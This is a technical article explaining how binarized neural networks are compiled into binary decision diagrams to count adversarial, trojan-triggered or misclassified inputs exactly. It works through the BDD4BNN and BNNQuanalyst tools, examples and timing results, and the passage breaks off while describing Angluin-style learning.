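# Counting the behaviours of binarized neural networks with binary decision diagrams, and the limits of exact analysis

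## What is being counted, and what is a binary decision diagram?

A neural network turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as a label, by passing numbers through layers of simple units called neurons. Most networks use fractional numbers that take up 32 or 64 bits each. A binarized neural network (BNN) allows only +1 and −1 for its weights (the fixed multipliers on the connections between neurons) and its activations (the values that neurons pass on). The few remaining real-valued parameters can be folded into thresholds. If the input also consists of bits, there are finitely many possible inputs, and the network gives each of them one label. Its behaviour is then a Boolean function (a rule that assigns true or false to every string of bits), and we can in principle count exactly how many inputs get the wrong label.

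Enumeration, which means running the network on every input, can produce that number only when there are few possible inputs. A black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels has 100 bits, so there are 2^100 such images, about 1.3 × 10^30. A binary decision diagram (BDD) is a graph of yes/no tests on the bits, in which one node can represent an enormous number of inputs. Once we have a network's BDD, we can compute the count from the graph without going through the inputs. Whether we can build the BDD depends on how large it grows.

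### The network, block by block

*Precise Quantitative Analysis of Binarized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) presents BNNQuanalyst, a tool that converts BNNs into BDDs and extends the earlier tool from *BDD4BNN* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021). The paper describes a BNN as a chain of blocks. Every block except the last is an internal block, which takes in a string of n values, each +1 or −1, and outputs another such string with one value for each neuron in the block. An internal block has three layers.

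The first is a linear layer. For each neuron it computes the sum

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b,

where the x's are the incoming values, the w's are the neuron's weights and b is a real-valued bias. Each product is +1 where input and weight agree and −1 where they differ. Leaving the bias aside, the sum is therefore the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements.

Batch normalization then rescales the result:

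t = α · (s − μ)/σ + γ.

Here μ and σ are a mean and a standard deviation, and α and γ are a scale and a shift that the network learns. The layer is used mainly to speed up training. Once training ends, all four numbers are constants.

The last step is the sign function, which outputs +1 if t is zero or more and −1 otherwise. The output block has a linear layer that computes one sum for each class, and the predicted class is the index of the largest sum. If two sums tie for the largest, the block picks the first.

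Each neuron can still be described in binary terms despite its five real numbers, because the sign function keeps only which side of zero t lies on. That depends only on whether the number of agreements reaches a fixed threshold or, when α is negative, stays below a threshold. Each neuron therefore computes a cardinality constraint, a condition that at least k of n literals are true, where a literal is a variable or its negation.

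Suppose a neuron has three inputs, all weights +1, no bias, and a batch normalization that changes nothing (α = σ = 1 and μ = γ = 0). The sum can be 3, 1, −1 or −3, and the neuron outputs +1 exactly when at least two of its inputs are +1. If we write 1 for +1 and 0 for −1, this is the majority function of three bits. If the second weight were −1 instead, the neuron would compute the majority of x₁, not-x₂ and x₃.

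Pixels in real images are rarely single bits. In the original design, the first layer could process 8-bit pixel values one bit at a time, weighting each bit by a power of two. Zhang and colleagues define the network on inputs of +1 and −1, so a greyscale image must be converted to black and white before they analyse it, and their counts apply to the black-and-white versions.

### Why engineers build such networks

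*Binarized Neural Networks* (Courbariaux, Hubara and colleagues, 2016) introduced the original design. A predecessor, BinaryConnect, had binarized the weights but not the activations. Training was difficult because the sign function is flat almost everywhere, so ordinary gradient methods get no signal through it. Courbariaux and colleagues kept a real-valued copy of every weight and used only its sign when computing the network's output. They passed the gradient through the sign function unchanged, but only when its input lay between −1 and 1. The trained network runs without the real-valued copies.

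Binarizing a network saves memory and arithmetic. Each weight takes one bit instead of 32, so the network needs 32 times less memory and 32 times fewer memory accesses. The product of two values from {+1, −1} is +1 exactly when they are equal, which a single logic gate (XNOR) can check, and the products can be added up by counting ones. Courbariaux and colleagues give the example of a type of reprogrammable chip on which a 32-bit floating-point multiplier takes up about 200 units of circuitry and an XNOR gate takes up one. Their binary matrix multiplication ran 3.4 times faster than the standard library for Nvidia graphics processors. On MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, their network ran 7 times faster than with a deliberately unoptimized version of ordinary arithmetic, and lost no accuracy.

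On easy tasks, BNNs were nearly as accurate as ordinary networks. The best BNN in the 2016 experiments misclassified 0.96% of MNIST test images, compared with 0.94% for an ordinary network. The gap was wider on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, where the error rates were 10.15% for the BNN and 7.62% for the best ordinary network. *A Review of Recent Advances of Binary Neural Networks for Edge Computing* (2020) judges the early binary networks unsatisfactory on larger datasets, because training could not set weights of +1 and −1 effectively. BNNs are therefore best suited to fairly narrow jobs on devices with little memory and power, such as sensors and other embedded systems.

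Avoiding floating-point arithmetic also helps anyone who wants to prove things about a network because, as Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) point out, there are no rounding effects to make the running program differ from the mathematical model. Analysing the ordinary network from which a low-precision one was derived is not enough, since Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that the low-precision version can lack properties the original had.

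### Whether there is one, or how many

To verify a network is to prove that it has some stated property. The property that researchers have studied most is robustness, the absence of adversarial inputs. An adversarial input is one that lies close to a given input but that the network classifies differently. (Zhang and colleagues compare with the true class of the given input, which comes to the same thing whenever the network gets that input right.)

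Early work asked whether any input near a given one violates a property, a yes/no question known as qualitative verification. Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications*, contrast this with quantitative verification, which counts the inputs that have the property. They argue for counting on the grounds that training is random and designers claim only that a network behaves well with high probability. A classifier with an ordinary error rate will make some of its errors close to correctly classified inputs, so finding one adversarial input only confirms what was expected. Zhang and colleagues write that such an input "almost surely exists". *Counting the Number of Solutions to Constraints* (2020) makes the related point that one counterexample invalidates the proof of a conventional program, whereas a few seem acceptable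 for a neural network.

If a network errs on one in every 100,000 inputs around an image, and that region holds about four million inputs, then the region contains about 40 adversarial inputs and the verdict is "not robust". A network that errs on half of the region gets the same verdict. Counting the adversarial inputs distinguishes the two networks. Dividing the count by the size of the region also gives a failure rate, which is how safety standards for autonomous vehicles specify requirements for components.

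This argument is limited because "almost surely" summarizes experience and depends on the size of the region. Very close to an input there may be no adversarial inputs at all, and a proof of that is more useful than any count above zero. A count also measures how common adversarial inputs are, which suits cases where errors occur by accident, but it doesn't measure how easily an attacker can find one. A clever attacker needs only one, so a network with 40 adversarial inputs in four million may be no safer against an attack than a network with 40,000.

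Counting is useful for properties other than robustness. Baluta and colleagues also consider trojan attacks, in which someone trains a network to give a chosen label whenever a trigger pattern appears in the input. They count the inputs with the trigger that get this label. For fairness, they count the cases in which changing a sensitive feature such as gender, with everything else equal, does not change the prediction. One can also count the inputs on which two networks disagree. In each case, the analyst writes the property as a true-or-false condition on bits and counts the bit strings that satisfy it.

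### The region over which one counts

A count is hard to interpret without knowing the input region, which is the set of inputs it covers. Dividing the count by the size of the region gives the fraction of inputs that have the property. If all inputs in the region are equally likely, this fraction is also the probability that a randomly drawn input has the property. Baluta and colleagues note that weighted counting could represent other distributions, but they leave this to future work.

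Two kinds of region recur. The Hamming distance between two bit strings is the number of positions in which they differ, and the Hamming ball of radius r around an input u contains every input at distance r or less from u. With n bits there are C(n, i) ways to choose which i bits to flip, where C(n, i) = n!/(i!(n − i)!), so the size of the ball is

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, r).

With 100 bits, a ball of radius 2 contains 1 + 100 + 4,950 = 5,051 inputs. Radius 3 gives 166,751 inputs and radius 4 gives 4,087,976. A computer can run a small network four million times without much trouble, so enumeration is still competitive with cleverer methods at these radii. At radius 10, the ball contains about 19 trillion inputs. The ball also grows with the number of bits. With 784 bits, the size of a full MNIST image, a ball of radius 4 contains 15.7 billion inputs.

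Most inputs in a ball lie at its edge. Of the 4,087,976 inputs in the ball of radius 4, 3,921,225 (96%) differ from the centre in exactly four bits, so the fraction of adversarial inputs in the ball mostly reflects those. Baluta and colleagues give the number of inputs within r flips as C(n, r), which leaves out the inputs nearer the centre. As the radius grows, the number of adversarial inputs cannot fall, because each ball contains all the smaller ones. The fraction can fall, as Zhang and colleagues note in *BDD4BNN*.

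The other kind of region leaves a chosen set of bits free and fixes the rest. If k bits are free, the region has 2^k members, which is about a million for k = 20 and about a billion for k = 30. A Hamming ball suits scattered noise that can change any few pixels, while a region with free bits suits a disturbance in a known place, such as a sticker over one corner of an image, which can change every pixel it covers. A Hamming ball of radius n and a region with all n bits free both contain all 2^n inputs.

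### The diagram

Bryant's *Graph-Based Algorithms for Boolean Function Manipulation* (1986) gave binary decision diagrams their current form, building on earlier versions by Lee and Akers. A diagram has one starting node, the root, and two end points, the leaves 0 and 1. Every node except the leaves is labelled with a variable and has two outgoing edges, one for the value 0 and one for the value 1. To evaluate the function a diagram represents on a given input, one starts at the root and follows the edge for the value of each node's variable until reaching a leaf, which gives the output.

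Bryant's addition was a fixed variable order. Along every path the variables appear in the same sequence, although a path may skip some of them. Two rules then shrink the graph:

- If both edges of a node lead to the same place, the test makes no difference, and the node goes.
- If two nodes test the same variable and their edges lead to the same places, one of them goes, and the edges that pointed to it now point to the other.

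A diagram is reduced when neither rule applies any longer. *A Circus of Circuits* (Amarilli, Arenas and colleagues, 2024) also describes looser kinds of diagram, in which different paths may test the variables in different orders. In work on counting BNN behaviours, however, BDD normally means the ordered and reduced kind.

For example, a full decision tree for the majority of three bits has seven tests: one of x₁, two of x₂ and four of x₃. If x₁ and x₂ are equal, the majority is their shared value whatever x₃ is, so the first rule removes the two tests of x₃ on those branches. If x₁ and x₂ differ, the majority is x₃, so the second rule merges the other two tests of x₃ into one, leaving four internal nodes.

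| Node | Tests | Edge for 0 leads to | Edge for 1 leads to | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (root) | x₁ | B | C | 4 |
| B | x₂ | leaf 0 | D | 1 |
| C | x₂ | D | leaf 1 | 3 |
| D | x₃ | leaf 0 | leaf 1 | 1 |

Bryant proved that, for a given variable order, each Boolean function has exactly one reduced diagram and that every other ordered diagram for the function is larger. The proof is by induction on the number of variables on which the function depends. The root must test the first of these variables in the order. Fixing that variable to 0 or to 1 leaves two functions of fewer variables, whose reduced diagrams are already known to be unique, so the whole diagram is unique too. We can therefore check whether two functions are equal by comparing their reduced diagrams under the same order, and whether a function is ever true by checking whether its diagram is anything other than the single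 leaf 0. Once we have the diagram for "this input is adversarial", finding out whether any adversarial input exists takes almost no computation.

### Counting from the leaves up

The last column of the table gives each node's count, which is the number of ways to set the node's own variable and all later ones so that the path from the node ends at leaf 1. Leaf 0 has count 0 and leaf 1 has count 1. The count of any other node is the sum of the counts at the ends of its two edges, except that each variable an edge skips doubles that edge's contribution, because the skipped variable can take either value.

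Node D tests the last variable, x₃, and has one edge to each leaf, so its count is 0 + 1 = 1. Node B has one edge to leaf 0 and one to D, so its count is also 0 + 1 = 1. At node C, the edge for 0 leads to D and contributes 1. The edge for 1 skips x₃ and leads to leaf 1. Since x₃ can take either value, this edge contributes 2, and the count of C is 1 + 2 = 3. The root's count is the sum of the counts of B and C, 1 + 3 = 4, so four of the eight inputs, or half, have a majority of ones.

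In general, number the variables 1 to n in their order and give both leaves the number n + 1. For a node v with number i(v), whose edges lead to the nodes low and high,

count(v) = count(low) · 2^(i(low) − i(v) − 1) + count(high) · 2^(i(high) − i(v) − 1).

If the root skips variables at the start of the order, its count also doubles once for each of them. Adding the counts without correcting for skipped variables is right only for diagrams in which every path tests every variable, as Amarilli and colleagues explain. On the majority function it gives 3, which is too low. The formula Bryant published in 1986 overcounts because it omits the "− 1" in the exponents, an error that Adnan Darwiche pointed out in 2001. On the majority function it gives 24, three times the number of possible inputs.

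The calculation treats each node once, so its running time grows in proportion to the number of nodes, regardless of the number of inputs, if adding or shifting a very long integer counts as one step. A diagram can have far fewer nodes than the inputs it represents, as a Hamming ball shows. An input lies in the ball of radius 4 around a 100-bit image exactly when at least 96 of its bits agree with the centre. This is a cardinality constraint, and Zhang and colleagues use a construction that turns "at least k of n" into a diagram with k(n − k + 1) + 2 nodes, including the leaves. The formula gives 2 · 2 + 2 = 6 nodes for the majority function and 482 for the ball, which contains 4,087,976 inputs.

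### What the operations cost

Counting takes little computation once the diagram exists. Most of the computation goes into building the diagram, which is done by starting from small diagrams and combining them. Bryant gives a single procedure for combining two functions with any logical connective, such as "and" or "or". It goes down both graphs together from their roots, always branching on whichever variable comes first in the order, and keeps a table of the pairs of nodes it has processed so that it never repeats one. The number of pairs is at most the product of the two graphs' sizes, which bounds both the running time and the size of the result.

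| Operation | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|
| Evaluate the function on one input | number of variables |
| Find one input for which it is true | number of variables |
| Count the inputs for which it is true | number of nodes |
| List all those inputs | number of variables × number of such inputs |
| Combine two diagrams | product of their numbers of nodes |
| Eliminate variables | number of nodes × 2^(2n), for n variables |

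The last row, from Zhang and colleagues, concerns networks with more than one block. Joining two blocks creates a diagram that contains variables for the values passed between them. To get a diagram of only inputs and labels, these intermediate variables must be eliminated, which is exponential in the worst case.

The bound for combining two diagrams cannot be lowered much, because Bryant gives pairs of functions whose combination has half as many nodes as the product of the two sizes. Combining several diagrams in a row can multiply their sizes at each step, so the bound allows three diagrams of a thousand nodes each to yield one with a billion. In Bryant's experience the worst case arose only when the final result was itself large, and many combinations stay small because the reduction rules keep merging nodes. One cannot tell which will happen from the sizes of the original diagrams alone.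 Most of the difficulty for a BNN lies in combining diagrams, since every neuron contributes a small one.

The variable order matters just as much. Bryant's example is the function "x₁ and x₂, or x₃ and x₄, or x₅ and x₆", whose diagram has 8 nodes when the variables are in numerical order. The function "x₁ and x₄, or x₂ and x₅, or x₃ and x₆" is the same except that the variables are renamed, but its diagram has 16 nodes in the same order. With n pairs of variables, the diagrams have 2n + 2 and 2^(n+1) nodes. For 100 variables, the first has 102 nodes and the second has about 2.3 × 10^15.

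Bryant explains the difference by imagining a machine that reads the bits one at a time in the given order. If partners are adjacent, the machine needs to store only the last bit and whether an earlier pair was complete. If all the first partners come before any of the second, it has to store every first partner, and n stored bits can take 2^n different values. The diagram needs a separate node for each situation that could still lead to a different answer.

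The same picture explains why single neurons have small diagrams. To decide whether at least k of n literals are true, the machine only has to keep a running total, whatever order it reads the bits in, so no order is better than another for a single neuron. Diagrams can grow large when many neurons read the same inputs through different weights, because the machine must then keep many running totals at once. A good order can make the diagram smaller, but finding the best one is NP-hard, and some functions, such as integer multiplication, have large diagrams under every order.

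### Other ways to get the number

Exact counting methods, such as BDDs and enumeration, compute the count with no error. Approximate model counting estimates the count using a logic solver and random parity constraints, each of which requires a random selection of bits to contain an even or an odd number of ones. The user chooses ε and δ, and the estimate is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true count with probability at least 1 − δ. Sampling runs the network on inputs drawn at random from the region and estimates the fraction from the observed frequency.

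## How is a binarized network turned into a decision diagram?

BDD4BNN and its successor BNNQuanalyst, both by Zhang and colleagues, build decision diagrams directly from a network's weights. They rewrite every neuron as a cardinality constraint, turn each constraint into a small diagram, and combine these diagrams block by block until only the input bits remain as variables. Each class then has one diagram, which is true for an input in the region exactly when the network assigns that input to the class. Combining the diagrams takes most of the computation, so most of the tools' design choices are meant to keep the diagrams small during that stage.

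### From a neuron to a threshold

A neuron outputs +1 when enough of its inputs agree with its weights. To find out how many are enough, write each incoming value as xₖ = 2zₖ − 1, where the bit zₖ is 1 for +1 and 0 for −1. If the weight wₖ is +1, the product wₖxₖ is 2zₖ − 1. If the weight is −1, the product is 1 − 2zₖ, which equals 2(1 − zₖ) − 1, and 1 − zₖ is the value of the negated bit. Both cases therefore have the form

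wₖxₖ = 2ℓₖ − 1,

where the literal ℓₖ is zₖ for a weight of +1 and not-zₖ for a weight of −1. Let L be the number of true literals among the n inputs. Adding up the products and the bias b gives

s = 2L − n + b.

After batch normalization and the sign function, the output is +1 exactly when α(s − μ)/σ + γ ≥ 0. Since σ is positive, only the sign of the scale α affects the form of the constraint.

If α is positive, s has to be at least μ − γσ/α. Substituting for s gives

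L ≥ ½(n + μ − b − γσ/α).

L is a whole number, so we can round the right-hand side up to the next integer k. The neuron outputs +1 when at least k of its n literals are true.

If α is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality, and L has to be at most ½(n + μ − b − γσ/α). A limit on the number of true literals is also a minimum for the number of false ones:

n − L ≥ ½(n − μ + b + γσ/α).

Rounding up again gives a cardinality constraint, but over the opposite literals. If α is zero, the input has no effect, so the neuron always outputs +1 when γ ≥ 0 and −1 otherwise.

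Zhang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that outputs +1 when 0.01 · (−x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + 2.7) ≥ 0. The factor 0.01 is positive, so it doesn't affect the sign. The threshold for the number of true literals is ½(3 − 2.7) = 0.15, which rounds up to 1, so the neuron's constraint is that at least one of not-x₁, x₂ and x₃ is true. Any constant from 1 up to but not including 3 would give the same function as 2.7. If the factor were −0.01, the neuron would output +1 only when at least ½(3 + 2.7) = 2.85 literals were false, which means all three.

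The rounding removes most of the detail in the real-valued parameters. With its weights fixed and a positive scale, a neuron with 100 inputs can compute only 102 different functions: one for each threshold from 1 to 100, one that is always true and one that is always false. The bias and the four batch normalization parameters only determine which of these it computes.

This derivation is common to most exact work on BNNs. Baluta and colleagues had already described each block as a conjunction of cardinality constraints, which they translated into clauses for a logic solver. *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (2020) simplifies the derivation by changing the network. The network's activations are 0 and 1 from the start, so they don't need to be converted from ±1, and its weights may also be 0, which removes the corresponding inputs from the constraint. *Efficient Certified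 Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025) still starts from the same kind of constraint for each neuron.

The derivation depends on every product being +1 or −1. If weights and activations have several bits each, a neuron compares a weighted sum with its threshold, and counting agreements is no longer enough to determine its output. *QVIP* (2022), which presents a verification method for such networks, says that decision diagrams can hardly be extended to them because the space of possible values is too large. Zhang and colleagues list the extension as future work.

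### Choosing among the classes

To express the output block's choice of the largest sum as cardinality constraints, we compare the classes two at a time. Take a class with weights wₖ and bias b, and a rival with weights w′ₖ and bias b′. The difference between their sums is

(w₁ − w′₁)x₁ + … + (wₙ − w′ₙ)xₙ + b − b′.

Wherever the two classes have the same weight, the term is zero and the input drops out. Wherever they have different weights, w′ₖ is −wₖ, so the term is 2wₖxₖ, or 2(2ℓₖ − 1). If the weights differ in d places and L of the literals in those places are true, the whole difference is 4L − 2d + b − b′. The first class therefore has at least as large a sum as its rival when

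L ≥ ¼(2d + b′ − b).

With equal biases, the inputs must agree with the class in at least half of the places where the two classes differ.

Ties go to the class listed first, so a class wins if it at least equals every rival listed after it and exceeds every rival listed before it. When the inequality is strict and its right-hand side is a whole number, the threshold is that number plus one. Otherwise, we round up as usual.

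The network outputs a class when that class passes the comparison with every other class. With c classes, each one has c − 1 constraints that must all hold, so the ten digits of MNIST require nine constraints per class and 90 in total. The rule for ties ensures that every input satisfies all the constraints of exactly one class. The final class diagrams therefore divide the input region without gaps or overlaps. An easy check on the result is that their counts must add up to the number of inputs in the region.

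### The grid

To count the true literals for "at least k of n literals", Zhang and colleagues arrange the diagram's nodes in a grid with k rows and n − k + 1 columns. A path reaches the node in row i and column j after i − 1 true literals and j − 1 false ones, so that node tests literal i + j − 1. The path then moves down one row if the literal is true, or right one column if it is false.

A path that leaves the grid at the bottom has passed through k true literals and ends at leaf 1. A path that leaves on the right has passed through n − k + 1 false literals, so at most k − 1 literals can be true, and it ends at leaf 0. The grid has k(n − k + 1) internal nodes. The diagram for the majority of three bits has this shape, with nodes A and B in its top row and C and D in its bottom row.

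Negated literals do not change the size of the grid, because a node for not-x₂ simply tests x₂ with its two outgoing edges swapped. For "at least three of x₁, not-x₂, x₃, not-x₄, x₅ and not-x₆", the grid has three rows and four columns, or 12 internal nodes, compared with 63 in a full decision tree. The grid is largest when k is about half of n. A neuron with 100 inputs needs at most 2,550 internal nodes, and one with 784 inputs needs at most 154,056.

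The tool fills in the grid from the bottom right corner. By the time it reaches a node, both of its successors already exist, and each is a leaf or tests a later variable. Adding the node therefore takes constant time, and the finished grid needs no reduction. In 2006 Niklas Eén and Niklas Sörensson published an algorithm that counts true literals in a similar way but builds the diagram recursively by dynamic programming. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, the direct construction was at least 20 times faster. For a constraint over 784 bits that allowed 200 of them to differ from a given image, the direct construction took 0.061 seconds and the recursive algorithm 1,123 seconds.

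Input regions are just as easy to encode. A Hamming ball of radius r contains the inputs that agree with the centre on at least n − r bits, and this constraint gives another grid, with n − r rows and r + 1 columns. For the five-bit centre 11100 and radius 2, the constraint is "at least three of x₁, x₂, x₃, not-x₄ and not-x₅". A region with free bits has a simpler diagram, a chain with one node for each fixed bit, where any wrong value leads straight to leaf 0. For the centre 1000 with the last two bits free, the region is "x₁ and not-x₂".

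### Joining neurons and blocks

A block has many neurons, and the next block takes all their outputs together as its input. For each neuron, the tool introduces a new variable y for the output and builds the diagram for "y is true if and only if the neuron's constraint holds". The conjunction of these diagrams describes the whole block. It is true for an input bit string and an output bit string exactly when the block turns the first into the second.

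To connect two blocks, the tool takes the conjunction of their diagrams and eliminates the intermediate variables by existential quantification. Removing a variable v from a function f gives a new function that is true when f is true for at least one value of v, which is the same as

(f with v = 0) or (f with v = 1).

In general this operation loses information, because the new function no longer shows which value of v made f true, or whether both did. Here it cannot distort the count, because a network is deterministic. Each input produces exactly one string of intermediate values, so removing those values neither merges two inputs nor causes an input to be counted twice.

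The full procedure in BNNQuanalyst goes as follows:

1. Build the diagram of the input region. This is the set of strings that can enter the first block.
2. Build the diagram of the block from its neurons, considering only the strings that can enter it.
3. Remove the block's input variables from a copy of this diagram. What remains is the set of output strings that can occur, and these are the strings that can enter the next block.
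4. Join the block to the blocks before it and remove the variables in between. The result relates the network's inputs directly to the block's outputs.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every internal block.
6. For each class, take the conjunction of its c − 1 constraints with the set of strings that can enter the output block. Join the result to the diagram from step 4 and remove the last intermediate variables.

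Zhang and colleagues prove that an input in the region belongs to a class's final diagram if and only if the network assigns it to that class. They keep a separate diagram for each class, so an analyst who cares about a single class needs only that class's diagram. They could instead merge the diagrams into one with several kinds of leaf.

In step 2, the tool must first link y to the constraint and only then restrict the inputs to those that can occur. The pseudocode in the 2021 preprint of *BDD4BNN* reverses this order. Read literally, it would allow every input outside the region to pass through the block with an output of all zeros. The 2023 version has the correct order.

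The conversion takes few diagram operations. For example, a network with 100 inputs, internal blocks of 50 and 20 neurons, and ten classes (100:50:20:10 in Zhang and colleagues' notation) has 70 neuron constraints and 90 class constraints, and converting it takes a few hundred operations. The running time depends almost entirely on the sizes of the diagrams. Zhang and colleagues report that removing variables worked well in their experiments despite its exponential worst case.

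They order the pixels row by row, from left to right, and put a block's input variables before its output variables. They do not search for a good variable order.

### A network worked by hand

A network with three inputs, two neurons and two classes is small enough to follow through every step. The first neuron has weights +1, +1 and +1, and the second has +1, −1 and +1. Neither has a bias, and batch normalization changes nothing. The threshold is ½ · 3 = 1.5, which rounds up to 2, so

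- y₁ is true when at least two of x₁, x₂ and x₃ are true;
- y₂ is true when at least two of x₁, not-x₂ and x₃ are true.

In the output block, class A has weights +1 and +1, class B has −1 and −1, and both biases are zero. The two classes' weights differ in both positions, so the threshold for A is ¼ · 4 = 1. If A is listed first, ties go to A, so the network outputs A when at least one of y₁ and y₂ is true.

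| x₁ x₂ x₃ | y₁ y₂ | Class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | 0 0 | B |
| 0 0 1 | 0 1 | A |
| 0 1 0 | 0 0 | B |
| 0 1 1 | 1 0 | A |
| 1 0 0 | 0 1 | A |
| 1 0 1 | 1 1 | A |
| 1 1 0 | 1 0 | A |
| 1 1 1 | 1 1 | A |

The diagrams make the enumeration in the table unnecessary. Each neuron's constraint is a two-by-two grid, so it has four internal nodes. The two grids are identical except that the edges leaving the tests of x₂ are swapped.

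To form "y₁ or y₂", we go down both grids together. Suppose x₁ is 0. If x₂ is also 0, we reach leaf 0 in the first grid and the test of x₃ in the second. If x₂ is 1, it is the other way round. The result of "or" is the test of x₃ in both cases, so we remove the test of x₂. If x₁ is 1 instead, we reach leaf 1 in one of the grids whatever the value of x₂, so the result is true without testing x₂ or x₃.

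The remaining diagram has two nodes. The root tests x₁. Its edge for 1 leads to leaf 1, and its edge for 0 leads to a test of x₃. The network therefore computes "x₁ or x₃", and x₂ does not affect the class, even though both neurons use it.

Counting the inputs in class A starts with the test of x₃, which has a count of 1. The root's edge for 0 skips x₂ and contributes 2 · 1 = 2. Its edge for 1 skips x₂ and x₃ and contributes 4. The network therefore puts 2 + 4 = 6 of the eight inputs in class A.

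The rule for ties has a large effect on the count. If class A were listed second, it would need a strictly larger sum, and its threshold would rise from 1 to 2. The network would then choose A only when y₁ and y₂ were both true, which happens when x₁ and x₃ are both true. The count would fall from six to two with no change to the weights or biases.

This calculation combined the two constraints directly, but the general procedure first builds a diagram that relates the three inputs to the two outputs. With the inputs tested first, this diagram has 13 internal nodes: one for x₁, two for x₂, four for x₃, four for y₁ and two for y₂. It is more than three times as large as either neuron's grid and more than six times as large as the final diagram. Similarly, in real networks, an intermediate diagram can exhaust the memory even if the final one would have fitted.

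The diagram has four tests of y₁ because the block can produce four different output strings. When all the inputs come before all the outputs, the diagram must have a separate node for each of these strings where the output tests begin, so its size is at least the number of different strings the block can produce.

### Leaving out values that cannot occur

Steps 2 and 3 of the procedure limit the number of strings in each block. Zhang and colleagues call this input propagation. Without it, the tool would have to build every later block's diagram for all possible inputs, including those the preceding block never produces.

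In the small network, the Hamming ball of radius 1 around the input 111 contains 111, 011, 101 and 110. Its constraint is "at least two of x₁, x₂ and x₃". This is also the first neuron's constraint, so y₁ is true for every input in the ball, and only the output strings 10 and 11 can occur. The output block assigns both to class A, so the ball contains no adversarial inputs, and the tool does not need to evaluate the output block on 00 or 01.

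The saving is much greater in a larger network. In the 100:50:20:10 network, the second block has 50 inputs and could receive 2^50 different strings, or about 10^15. If the input region is a ball of radius 2, it contains only 5,051 images, so at most that many strings can occur.

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of input propagation on this network and on a larger one, 100:100:50:10. They used balls of radius 2, 3 and 4 around one MNIST image of a zero, reduced to 10 by 10 pixels, and ran each case with 1, 10, 20 and 39 parallel workers. With input propagation, all 24 combinations finished, 18 of them in under ten seconds and the slowest in about ten minutes. Without it, every run either exceeded the eight-hour limit or used up 256 gigabytes of memory.

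The failures at radius 2 are striking because running the network on each of the 5,051 images in the ball would give the count. Nearly all the work in the failed runs went into strings that no image in the ball can produce. Without input propagation, direct encoding would be of little use for networks of this size. Zhang and colleagues credit input propagation with a key role in their tool's advantage over approximate model counting.

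Input propagation helps less when almost every string can occur. Zhang and colleagues also tried it on very small networks, with all possible inputs as the region. They used these networks only to test the method, and the best classified about a third of MNIST images correctly. The network 36:15:10:10 has 2^36 possible inputs but only 2^15 possible output strings from its first block, and nearly all of those strings occur. Excluding the few strings that never occur saved nothing, and the extra operations made the construction slower. The same happened with 25:25:25:20:10.

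Propagation did save time on two networks whose first block has more outputs than inputs. In 16:25:20:10, the 16 input bits allow only 65,536 inputs, so the first block can produce at most 65,536 of its 33.6 million possible output strings. On 16:64:32:20:10, whose first block has 64 neurons, the tool finished the whole network in seconds with propagation but ran out of time on the second block without it, even with 39 workers.

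### Combining in halves and in parallel

The tool also reduces computation through the order in which it combines the diagrams of a block's neurons. The obvious method starts with one neuron's diagram and adds the others one at a time, so every operation involves the growing diagram, and most operations are on large diagrams.

Zhang and colleagues instead split the neurons into two halves, build a diagram for each half by splitting it again in the same way, and combine the two. This gives the same final diagram as adding neurons one at a time, and for eight neurons both methods need seven conjunctions. Adding neurons one at a time produces one diagram of each size from two to eight neurons, while splitting produces four diagrams that cover two neurons, two that cover four, and one that covers all eight.

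At the lowest level, the tool also restricts each pair of neurons to the strings that can enter the block, which avoids building large diagrams for the full input space and then cutting them down. It does not use splitting for the output block because, with only nine constraints per class, the additional conjunctions would add more computation than they saved.

Parallel computing reduces the time further. BDD4BNN used CUDD, a software package for decision diagrams, on a single processor core. BNNQuanalyst can also use Sylvan, a package that spreads individual diagram operations over several workers. It also builds the two halves of an internal block in parallel, and does the same for the diagrams of the different classes in the output block.

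The table gives the average time in seconds for the two 100-input networks. Every run used input propagation and the same image of a zero. The machine had 20 processor cores, each of which could run two workers.

| Network | Radius | CUDD, one neuron at a time | CUDD, in halves | Sylvan, in halves, 1 worker | Sylvan, in halves, 39 workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100:50:20:10 | 2 | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.42 | 0.66 |
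| 100:50:20:10 | 3 | 6.67 | 1.88 | 1.17 | 0.83 |
| 100:50:20:10 | 4 | 165.5 | 71.4 | 39.9 | 2.87 |
| 100:100:50:10 | 2 | 10.1 | 2.66 | 1.74 | 2.09 |
| 100:100:50:10 | 3 | 348 | 86.1 | 36.0 | 4.04 |
| 100:100:50:10 | 4 | 6,319 | 1,599 | 604 | 36.8 |

Splitting made the construction between 2.3 and 4 times faster. In the largest case, switching from CUDD to Sylvan with a single worker made it another 2.6 times faster, and going from 1 to 39 workers made it a further 16 times faster. Together, the three changes reduced the time from an hour and 45 minutes to 37 seconds. At radius 2, the additional workers made the construction slower because coordinating them took more time than they saved.

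These gains are modest compared with the effect of input propagation. They are constant factors, which a larger network or radius quickly cancels out. In the bigger network, each increase of the radius by one multiplied the single-worker time by about 17 to 21, which is roughly the speedup from using 39 workers.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to build all the blocks of a network at once. They had to switch off input propagation to do this, because the strings that can enter a block are not known until the preceding block is finished. They expected the method to help when the region was the full input space, where propagation matters least. It did not help, even on the small networks, because building several blocks at once left fewer workers for the operations within each block.

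## What other ways of compiling a network have been tried?

Direct encoding builds the diagram from the network's weights and requires every weight to be +1 or −1. Some researchers have instead reconstructed the diagram from the network's outputs, or compiled neurons with real-valued weights. Others have replaced the binary decision diagram with representations that can be much smaller.

### Learning the diagram from the network's answers

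Shih, Darwiche and Choi (2019), in *Verifying Binarized Neural Networks by Angluin-Style Learning*, obtain the diagram with a learning algorithm. Angluin showed in 1987 how to reconstruct an unknown finite automaton, a simple machine that reads a string symbol by symbol and accepts or rejects it. An ordered BDD works in much the same way, since it reads bits in a fixed order and ends at 0 or 1. The algorithm uses two kinds of query:

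- A membership query finds the class of one input. The algorithm runs the network on it.
- An equivalence query checks whether the current diagram agrees with the network on the whole input region. A SAT solver (a program that looks for an assignment that makes a Boolean formula true) searches the region for an input on which the two differ. If there is none, the diagram is finished.

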